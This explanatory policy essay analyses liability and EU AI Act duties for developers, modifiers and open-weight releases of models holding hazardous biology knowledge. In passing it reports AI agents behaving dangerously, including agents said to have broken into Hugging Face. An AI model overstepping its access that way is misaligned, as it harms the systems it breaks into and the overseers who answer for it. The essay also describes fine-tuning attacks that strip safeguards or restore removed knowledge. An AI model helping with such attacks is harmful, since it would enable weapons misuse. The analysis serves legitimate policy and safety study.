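Juries sometimes put most of the fault on a party other than the criminal. In a separate case over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a New York jury in 2005 assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, which had not secured its car park, and 32% to the terrorists. The state's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had immunity as a public body. The American Law Institute's apportionment rules make a party that failed to guard against a particular crime jointly liable for the criminal's share, however the jury divides the fault, but not every state follows them.

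Under the European Union's directive, the victims could collect the full $100 million from the developer, because a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the laboratory also counted as a manufacturer, they could collect from it instead, and whichever firm paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. Dividing the loss by fault would again produce shares of $66.7 million and $33.3 million. If the laboratory's change was not substantial, it would not be liable under the directive, and the developer would bear the whole loss unless it could recover some of it from the laboratory under national negligence law.

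#### Where the percentages come from

Courts have no formula for using a model's history to divide liability into percentages. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have them consider the extent to which each firm caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Knowledge of the model would usually count against the developer, while closeness to the attack would count against the laboratory. The bill doesn't weight these factors, so two juries could reach very different results on the same facts.

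Hilbert would trace the deliberate choices people made at each stage, from the training objective to the oversight of the finished product, and give more responsibility to those whose intentions were specific and whose harms were foreseeable. In the example, choosing papers on dangerous viruses is a very specific act, so this approach could give the laboratory more than 30%. A developer that knowingly left out a cheap filter also made a deliberate choice. Hilbert accepts that dividing shares among many contributors remains a gap in current law.

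The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a biological incident can start in one country and harm people in several others. Courts in those countries may apply different rules to the same two firms.

### How indemnities and insurance move the loss

Contracts between firms often change how a court's division of the loss finally falls. In an indemnity, for example, one firm promises to reimburse another for certain losses. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to firms that have little ability to test the model or make it safe.

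Suppose the laboratory has promised to reimburse the developer for any claim. Under several liability, it owes $30 million to the victims and $60 million to the developer. If it has $90 million, the developer ends up paying nothing. If it has only $50 million, it goes bankrupt, and its creditors share the money in proportion to what it owes them. The developer gets back $33.3 million, and the victims get $16.7 million from the laboratory instead of $30 million. With the developer's $60 million, the victims receive $76.7 million in total, instead of the $90 million they would have received without the indemnity.

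Joint and several liability protects the victims from this. They collect $100 million from the developer, which recovers $50 million from the laboratory and bears the other $50 million.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would void indemnities in favour of frontier developers. The developer could still raise its fees to cover the risk, as Tsoy's model predicts, but a laboratory can budget for a higher fee more easily than for a sudden bill of $90 million. The developer would also have more reason to filter out hazardous knowledge than if it were indemnified.

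The European Union's directive stops firms from using contracts to limit what victims can claim, but it generally lets firms divide the loss between themselves. A manufacturer can even waive its claim against a small or very small software company whose product it uses. If the developer in the example were such a company, and the laboratory had built the developer's model into a product and waived its claim, the laboratory could pay the full $100 million and recover nothing from the developer.

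Insurance moves the loss to a company that neither trained nor used the model. If the developer owes $60 million and its policy covers up to $40 million, the insurer pays $40 million and the developer pays the remaining $20 million. The developer pays premiums for this coverage, so its customers may bear much of the cost in the long run.

Insurance can make a firm less careful because somebody else will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can more than make up for this if they inspect their customers, charge them according to risk and refuse to cover careless ones. For example, an insurer could fine-tune a model on hazardous text before setting the premium, and charge less if the removed knowledge returned slowly.

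Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, as a weapon attack would. But ordinary policies typically exclude such risks, so Trout proposes that governments require major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer the developers jointly own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal depends on an insurer being able to price the risk of an event that has never happened.

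### Liability without a defect

Some lawyers would drop the question of defect. American law already makes firms pay for harm from unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, no matter how careful they were. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this group because no safeguard removes all of its risk to digital infrastructure. Under this rule, judges and juries would no longer have to study current research to decide what reasonable care required.

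Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, which makes it an awkward fit for stolen data. That is less of a problem for a biological weapon, which causes physical harm. A bigger problem is that the doctrine usually excludes activities in common use, and more than a billion people now use AI. A court might have to treat training or releasing the most capable models, rather than using AI in general, as the dangerous activity.

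The division of the loss also depends on who is liable. Porcaro suggests making the hosting provider and the user jointly liable. In the example, the laboratory hosted the model until the theft and the attacker used it, so the developer might pay nothing even though it could have filtered the data. The Future of Life Institute (2026) instead proposes holding frontier developers strictly liable and letting victims sue them directly.

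Charging developers in this way would encourage them to filter. Victims would no longer have to argue about alternative designs, but they would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack. However, as in Shavell's example, the laboratory would have no financial reason to lock its machine, so the law would need to let the developer recover part of the money from a careless laboratory.

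Another objection to strict liability is that firms may stop using a technology if they can neither manage nor insure the liability. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) raise this in *Law at the Speed of AI* about firms that deploy AI agents. In the case of hazardous knowledge, that result would be reasonable for a model whose risks exceed its benefits, but bad if a careful vaccine laboratory gave up a useful tool.

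### Shares modelled on the Superfund law

The US Superfund law of 1980 can make the current owner of a polluted site, its past operators, and the firms that sent or carried waste there pay for the clean-up, even if none of them was careless. Liability is usually joint and several unless a firm can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Firms that pay can seek contributions from the others, and courts often consider how much waste each firm sent, how toxic it was and how careful the firm had been. Hilbert names environmental law among the precedents for improving AI liability.

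A similar law for models could charge everyone who added to the hazard, including the developer, the modifier and perhaps a data supplier. It could also use a levy on the industry to cover shares that can't be collected, as Superfund has done with taxes on oil and chemicals. In the $100 million example, the developer would pay $60 million, the laboratory would pay $30 million, and the fund would cover the attacker's $10 million.

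Working out each party's share would be much harder than at a waste site, where a court can count barrels. Superfund cases are also known for long and expensive disputes over who owes what. A flat levy would charge developers the same amount whether or not they filter out hazardous knowledge, so the law would need to lower the rate for developers whose models resist relearning.

Superfund mainly pays for cleaning up land, and people who fall ill from the pollution have to sue under other laws. It is therefore a better precedent for paying to remove hazardous knowledge than for compensating the victims of an attack. For example, a fund could pay to repair a widely used model whose developer has gone bankrupt, then recover the cost from the firms that profited from the model.

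### When the loss is larger than the firm

No rule for dividing damages can make a firm pay more than it has. Let *H* be the harm from an attack, *A* the most the developer can pay, and *d* the amount by which some precaution reduces the chance of an attack. The public gains *Hd* from the precaution, but liability gives the developer a reason to spend only *Ad* on it.

In the earlier example of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, filtering was worth its cost to the public if it lowered the chance of an attack by at least 1 in 24,000, and a durable repair was worth its cost if it lowered the chance by at least 1 in 83. A developer that could pay at most $500 million would save money only if filtering lowered the chance by more than about 1 in 1,200, or if the repair lowered it by more than about 1 in 4. Liability might therefore still lead this developer to filter, but it would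 almost never lead it to repair a finished model.

Joint and several liability helps only while another liable firm can pay. Compulsory insurance raises the amount available, but a pandemic could cost more than any insurer can pay. The European Union's directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable firms are insolvent. Such a scheme would help victims, but it would not have given the bankrupt developer a reason to be more careful. A law that requires developers to filter data before training avoids this problem, because they must do the work while they can still pay for it.

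## How the EU AI Act divides duties between developers and modifiers

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks before anyone is hurt, but it does not specifically require them to filter their training data. A firm that modifies a model has almost no duties under the Act's rules for models unless it does a very large amount of further training.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that firms build on models. The retailer's chatbot is a system built on a foundation model.

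### Which models the Act covers

The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many products. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the threshold may count if its abilities are unusually broad.

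The Commission first suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold after deciding that its examples of models below 10²³ came from academics and non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover. O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is between the first and final thresholds. A company could probably sell an unfiltered model of that size in the EU without any duties under these rules.

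The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having it. Systemic risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models, can seriously harm public health or security, and can spread through the firms that build on a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, even if training hasn't started. The developer can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept that safeguards have made it safe. Filtering therefore doesn't exempt a developer from the stricter rules for these models, though it can help the developer comply with them.

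The stricter rules, which cover models with systemic risk, apply to very few companies. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed there would be only about 5 to 15. By comparison, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP when the guidelines came out.

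### What developers must do

The main duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. The firm can be anywhere in the world, and the model can be free. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
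- give information to firms that build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Some openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties, but models with systemic risk are not. Article 55 gives providers of these models four more duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Of these, only the duty to reduce systemic risks might oblige a developer to remove hazardous knowledge.

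Article 53 could help deployers learn what a developer has removed. The European Commission's answers to common questions list what a developer must tell firms that build on its model: the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what a firm needs to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Filtering is a form of curation, so a developer that filters should probably mention it. But the list does not clearly require the developer to tell the vaccine laboratory which knowledge it removed, which it only suppressed, or how to check whether suppressed knowledge has returned. A firm that gets too little information can complain through a channel the AI Office has opened for such firms, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

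A deployer can also become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and a firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document training it may know nothing about.

### Whether a developer has to filter

Providers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess several risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

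The chapter lists filtering as one possible safeguard. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the listed measures as examples that "may be appropriate", including filtering and cleaning training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving people access in stages, and offering deployers tools to reduce risks. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* gives a very similar list. Neither firm mentions unlearning. A developer could present unlearning as a change in behaviour, but refusal training would fit that description equally well.

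Two other parts of the chapter make filtering harder to avoid. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one conclusively rules out the risk. The chapter also calls for safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, with the robustness required depending on how the developer releases the model. Filtering costs a frontier developer little and, in tests by O'Brien and colleagues, resisted fine-tuning far better than safeguards added later. The AI Office would therefore have good reason to question a developer that published the weights of an unfiltered model with systemic risk. A developer that kept the weights on its own servers could more plausibly argue that refusals and monitoring were enough.

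The Commission's guidelines mention unlearning only to limit when a developer must do it. Developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain it or apply unlearning to it if they cannot do so for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately hard. They must explain such cases in their copyright policy and training summary, so the exception seems to be about copyright and transparency, and probably does not excuse a developer from reducing the risk of a biological attack.

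The code also requires each provider to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it was done properly. People in these roles must have enough staff, money and computing power. That requirement could help a safety team get a budget for filtering, but it doesn't divide work between the developer and its customers.

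Signing the code does not guarantee that a developer has complied with the law. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that only following a harmonised standard, an official EU technical standard, creates a legal presumption of compliance. As of the briefing's October 2026 update, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

The EU divides responsibility more clearly for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned providers from putting an AI system on the market without reasonable precautions if people can foreseeably use it to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of someone without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible precautions, starting with data cleaning and including refusal training and filters. A deployer breaks the ban only if it deliberately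 uses a system to make such material.

A similar rule for hazardous knowledge would cover smaller models, because this ban has no compute threshold. It would not make filtering compulsory, since a provider can choose other precautions if they work well enough. It would also do little about determined modifiers, because the precautions need only account for foreseeable attempts to get around them that do not involve significant technical changes.

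### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

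For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, one third is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the price used earlier, $200 million for the full training run, that much further training would cost about $67 million.

A modifier may not know how much compute the developer used. If it has no reasonable way to find out or make an estimate, it uses a fixed figure instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk;
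- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

Each of these figures is one third of the corresponding threshold for the original models. The first is one tenth of the real limit for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can subject its customers to a much stricter limit.

A modifier that becomes a provider is usually responsible only for its own modification. It must document the modification and the new training data, apply a copyright policy to that data, and publish a summary of it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless an open-source exemption applies.

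The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines don't limit those duties to the modification, so the modifier may have to test and protect the whole model.

Besides compute, control of the weights may matter, because the Commission says it may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and a laboratory that only sends examples to such a service may therefore not be the modifier.

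A modifier becomes a provider only if it also places its model on the market. If the vaccine laboratory keeps its modified copy for internal research, it might never become a provider, no matter how much compute it used. The Commission does count internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for other people, which might cover some vaccine work. But an attacker can steal a copy from a badly secured machine whether or not the laboratory has placed it on the market.

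The guidelines apply only to the AI Act. Under the EU's product liability directive, a much smaller change could make the laboratory a manufacturer, and it might then have to compensate victims even though the AI Act gave it none of a provider's duties to prevent the harm.

### Testing the rule on attack and repair

The longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. By the usual formula, it took:

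6 × 6.86 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training the model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the attack used about 0.05% as much. To exceed one third of the training compute, the attacker would have needed more than 183 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used.

The model was too small to be presumed a general-purpose model, but a larger one would not change the conclusion. The number of parameters appears in both the training compute and the fine-tuning compute, so it cancels out of the ratio, leaving the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of training tokens. If a frontier model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take only 0.0015% of the original compute.

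The most durable removal by Lee and colleagues took 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining, far more than the smaller changes in the table.

| Change to the model | Share of original training compute | More than one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology | 0.05% | No |
| Restoring viral proteins to a protein model with 3 billion parameters | Less than 0.5% | No |
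| Weaker repair of a small arithmetic model | About 20% | No |
| Weaker repair of a small language model | About 35% | Barely |
| Repair as durable as retraining on filtered data | 60–80% | Yes |

The Commission allows firms a 30% margin of error when they estimate their compute, so a firm that made the weaker repair to a language model might reasonably estimate the repair's compute as above or below the limit.

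A deployer that durably removed hazardous knowledge could therefore become a provider, even though a laboratory that restored it would not. If the original model had systemic risk, the deployer would take on the Article 55 duties because it had made the model safer. This is an inference from the Commission's indicative criterion, and the guidelines do not discuss the case. The deployer could object that the repaired model was as general as before and that its other abilities had hardly changed. But the repair is meant to change a capability and lower a systemic risk, and the guidelines refer to a significant change without saying that it has to be for the worse.

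The extra duties for removing hazardous knowledge will probably matter less in practice than the lack of duties for restoring it. Hardly any deployer could afford a durable repair of a frontier model. A large bank might pay for a durable repair of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1.2 million to $1.6 million at the same price per operation. That model would normally be below the threshold for systemic risk, so the bank would mostly have to document its changes. A small laboratory can sometimes afford to restore hazardous knowledge, and the one-third rule would not cover that.

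### The case for and against the threshold

The one-third rule is predictable because a firm can estimate its compute before it starts work by multiplying parameters by tokens, without waiting for a regulator to judge what its model can do. The limit is relative, so it also applies evenly to small and large models. The same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would cover more changes to large models than to small ones.

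The rule benefits small firms most. The European Commission expects it to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Hugging Face alone hosts a large number of fine-tuned models, and if each one required a full risk assessment, the AI Office would receive far more assessments than it could review, most of them for harmless models.

The rule also leaves most of the responsibility with the developer. The Commission justifies the limit partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the developer should often be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the developer of a frontier model has to consider in its risk assessment that somebody may fine-tune the model on hazardous papers. This is consistent with the least-cost avoider principle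 if the developer can reduce the risk.

The main objection is that compute measures how much a modifier trains a model, while the danger depends mostly on what the training teaches it. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Removing GPT-4's safeguards took only a few hundred harmful examples, far too little training to reach the rule's threshold.

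The Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. But according to its published answers, modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed one third. A laboratory below that figure would reasonably conclude from those answers that it had no obligations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission expects few modifications to reach one third now, but more in future as modifiers use more compute.

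The rule is also unclear when several firms work on the same model. Each modifier seems to count only its own training, so five firms in a row could each use 10% of the original compute, half of it in total, and perhaps none of them would become a provider. By contrast, when a developer merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission counts the compute that went into all of them. If modifiers must count the same way, a merge that takes seconds could exceed the limit.

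Sometimes neither the developer nor the modifier has a duty to reduce the risk. If the original model is not classified as having systemic risk under the Act, its developer has only the duties in Article 53, and a modifier that uses less than one third of the original model's training compute has no duties as a provider. The Commission could designate the original model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to identify the danger.

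For hazardous knowledge, a better rule would also consider the subject of the training data. A firm that fine-tuned a capable model on papers about making viruses more dangerous could have a duty to test the result and secure the weights, however little compute it used. The compute threshold could still apply to ordinary documentation. This rule would be less predictable because regulators would have to define the hazardous subjects, but it would cover the vaccine laboratory while adding no duties for almost all other modifiers.

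### Other ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues see practical problems with regulating modifiers directly. Modifiers are numerous, diverse and rapidly increasing, so checking them all would be difficult and could discourage useful work. A government could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks, for example by restricting what changes customers can make, or it could rely on voluntary guidance and tort law. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to regulate the original developers, and they would add duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's approach is similar, but it uses compute to choose which modifiers to regulate. A modifier like the vaccine laboratory could raise the risk a great deal with very little compute. Restrictions by the developer would also work much better on a fine-tuning service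 than on weights the laboratory had already downloaded.

California considered a different threshold in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. If fine-tuning one of these models took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model, and whoever made it would have had duties under the bill. Otherwise, the fine-tuned version would have been a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

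The EU and California limits are almost the same for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. For one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the EU limit rises to about 3.3 × 10²⁶, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵. For smaller changes, developers have to infer from the EU guidelines that they should consider foreseeable modifications, whereas California's SB 1047 would have explicitly included derivatives in their duty of care. That would have given developers a stronger reason to filter, but could also have made them responsible for changes they had no practical way to prevent.

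### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's new powers allow it to demand information, get access to models for testing, require developers to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

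The maximum fine is far more than a frontier developer would spend on the computing needed to filter its data. But the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so it is unlikely to fine a developer as its first response to a missing filter.

In July 2026, just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left the thresholds for general-purpose models and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. They removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally binding across the EU, so the code's list of safeguards remains voluntary unless the EU changes the law again.

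The Omnibus changed the rules for AI systems much more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the developer sells its own chatbot, the AI Office will usually supervise both the chatbot and the model. If the retailer builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, national authorities will usually supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model.

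Some of the delayed rules could help deployers get information. If a hospital turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to tell it about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may make its system high-risk. A developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system will also have to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This might let the hospital ask about removed or suppressed knowledge, but only as far as it needs the answer to comply with the Act.

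The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. After several incidents in which AI agents behaved dangerously, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

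According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission was asking about agents and did not ask whether the companies had removed hazardous knowledge from their models. By early December, it did not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules.

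The authorities still depend heavily on what developers tell them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, which urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. The same capacity would help with filtering, because a regulator cannot tell from a developer's description of its filter how much hazardous text got through.

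The one-third rule appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The Commission has said it may revise the guidelines as technology and the market develop, and it could do so without a new law. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule authoritatively on when a modifier becomes a provider.

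## When the developer has released the weights or cannot be reached

A developer that keeps its weights private can replace a model found to contain dangerous virology knowledge, and raise its fees to pay for the work. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't replace the copies other people hold or raise fees on them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can get around its built-in safeguards.

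### Why removal has to come before release

Suppose an unfiltered model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year. Suppose also that filtering the training data would halve the risk.

If the model is closed and the developer finds and fixes the problem after 30 days, filtering would have prevented only about $41,000 of expected loss, compared with $2.5 million if the weights are public and attackers can use them for five years. The computing for a frontier developer's filter costs an estimated $420,000, so in this example filtering is worth the cost only for the open developer. The example favors the closed developer by assuming that it notices the problem, which it might never do.

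Five years may be too long, though. If another developer published an equally capable unfiltered model six months later, an attacker could switch to it, and the first developer's filter would have prevented only $250,000 of expected loss.

A developer can also run a model on its own servers for a few months, watch how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. This staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, includes staged release among its 15 strategies.

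### Why the cost is harder to pass on

Someone who downloads the weights usually pays nothing, and the developer may not know who they are. The developer can't ask them to share the cost of filtering or to cover its legal losses. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Partnership on AI warns that developers may struggle to enforce it.

Some developers who release a model's weights also sell access to it through their own servers, but competition limits what they can charge. Suppose running the model costs $1 per million tokens and the developer charges $1.10 to recover what it spent on filtering. A cloud company can download the weights, charge $1.05 and still make a profit, because it never paid for the filtering.

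A large developer can absorb a $420,000 filtering bill anyway, but it would have much more trouble absorbing a $120 million repair after training.

### Should whoever adapts the model pay first?

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes a "liability matrix" for AI. It separates exogenous problems, which arise regardless of what the provider or users do, from endogenous ones, which arise from strategic behaviour such as gaming the system.

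| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Endogenous | Deployer liable | Both jointly liable |

Their example is a car park with a system that reads number plates. If the country changes its plates, the developer should update the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss.

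For open models, they would put liability "first and foremost" on the deployer who adapts the model. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Whoever adapts an open model for a specific purpose triggers the endogenous risks.
2. Open models are transparent, and open-source communities have a history of fixing faults quickly.
3. Too much liability for developers favours large firms and slows work in new areas.

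The first premise holds for a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on hazardous papers, but not for knowledge that was already in the model, because whoever adapted the model did not put it there. The matrix also deals with poor data, such as outdated or manipulated records, while hazardous virology is dangerous because it is accurate.

The second premise fits web browsers better than it fits models that contain hazardous knowledge. A browser update protects everyone who installs it, but an attacker who wants the hazardous knowledge will keep the old model. Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence comparing the security of open and closed software.

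The third premise has some force, since filtering can add 18% to a small developer's training costs. But legal risk is a similar burden for small deployers, who can do less about it. The paper acknowledges that the last firm in the chain may lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to fix a fault. For continuously updated systems, it would let developers escape liability only if they disclosed enough about their inputs. The same condition would be useful for open models, because a developer that wanted the laboratory to be liable would first have to explain how it had filtered its data.

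### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, starts from the premise that publishing weights divides control among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and release. The site that hosts the files controls what it tells people about a model's origin and which access restrictions it applies. Product builders control data, tools and permissions, and users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Each can prevent some harm, so each should answer for its own choices.

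Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, openly favours open weights. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually.

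These are conditions for a ban, and a developer could not fairly cite them to avoid filtering. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

Buytaert treats releasing the model as one of the choices the developer must answer for. Otherwise, if courts looked only at who had control last, a developer could reduce its liability by releasing the weights.

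### Is the release what creates the risk?

Some people would go further and hold the developer responsible for whatever follows a release. They argue that the developer could have kept the weights private, that nobody can undo publication, and that developers know people will modify what they publish.

The claim about publication is very hard to dispute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. The claim about modification is also strong. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

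But the developer did not necessarily cause all the later harm. A release adds only the danger beyond what an attacker could already get elsewhere, and someone who modifies the model may add more. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that closed developers can monitor use and suspend accounts, but argues that managing risk is a shared task. Releases also help those who will never have the resources to train such a model, which according to the law and policy journal Just Security includes most governments, universities and start-ups.

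The three views lead to different results in particular cases:

| What happened | Adapter pays first | Responsibility follows control | Developer pays for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses an unfiltered model exactly as published | No firm pays | Developer | Developer |
| The laboratory restores knowledge the developer had removed, and an attacker steals its copy | Laboratory | Laboratory | Developer |
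| An online group compresses a model and weakens its safeguards by accident | The group | The group, and the developer if it never tested compression | Developer |

Charging the adapter first leaves the victims in the top row with only an attacker to sue. In the middle row, charging the developer for every release makes a careful developer pay for something only the laboratory could have prevented. Charging whoever controlled the relevant choice gives the most reasonable results, although a court would have to find out who made each choice.

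### What open developers have paid for themselves

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered their training data for hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Reusing a filter avoids much of the set-up cost, so a developer with paying customers for its closed models can protect an open one cheaply.

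OpenAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of, say, $1 million or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI does not give the cost of the test, but if it spent as much as this attacker could, the test cost more than twice the $420,000 estimated for a frontier filter.

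The results were fairly reassuring. The fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek open model with web browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close.

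OpenAI probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added, because it did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way. Still, if each release is compared with the best open model already available, ten developers could together add a lot of danger without any one of them adding much.

OpenAI also checked whether halving the biology data had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. The two models had similar biology scores, and OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". This is better evidence against partial filtering than against filtering in general, since O'Brien and colleagues removed all the documents they flagged and got scores close to chance. A deployer can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless the developer also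 provides test results.

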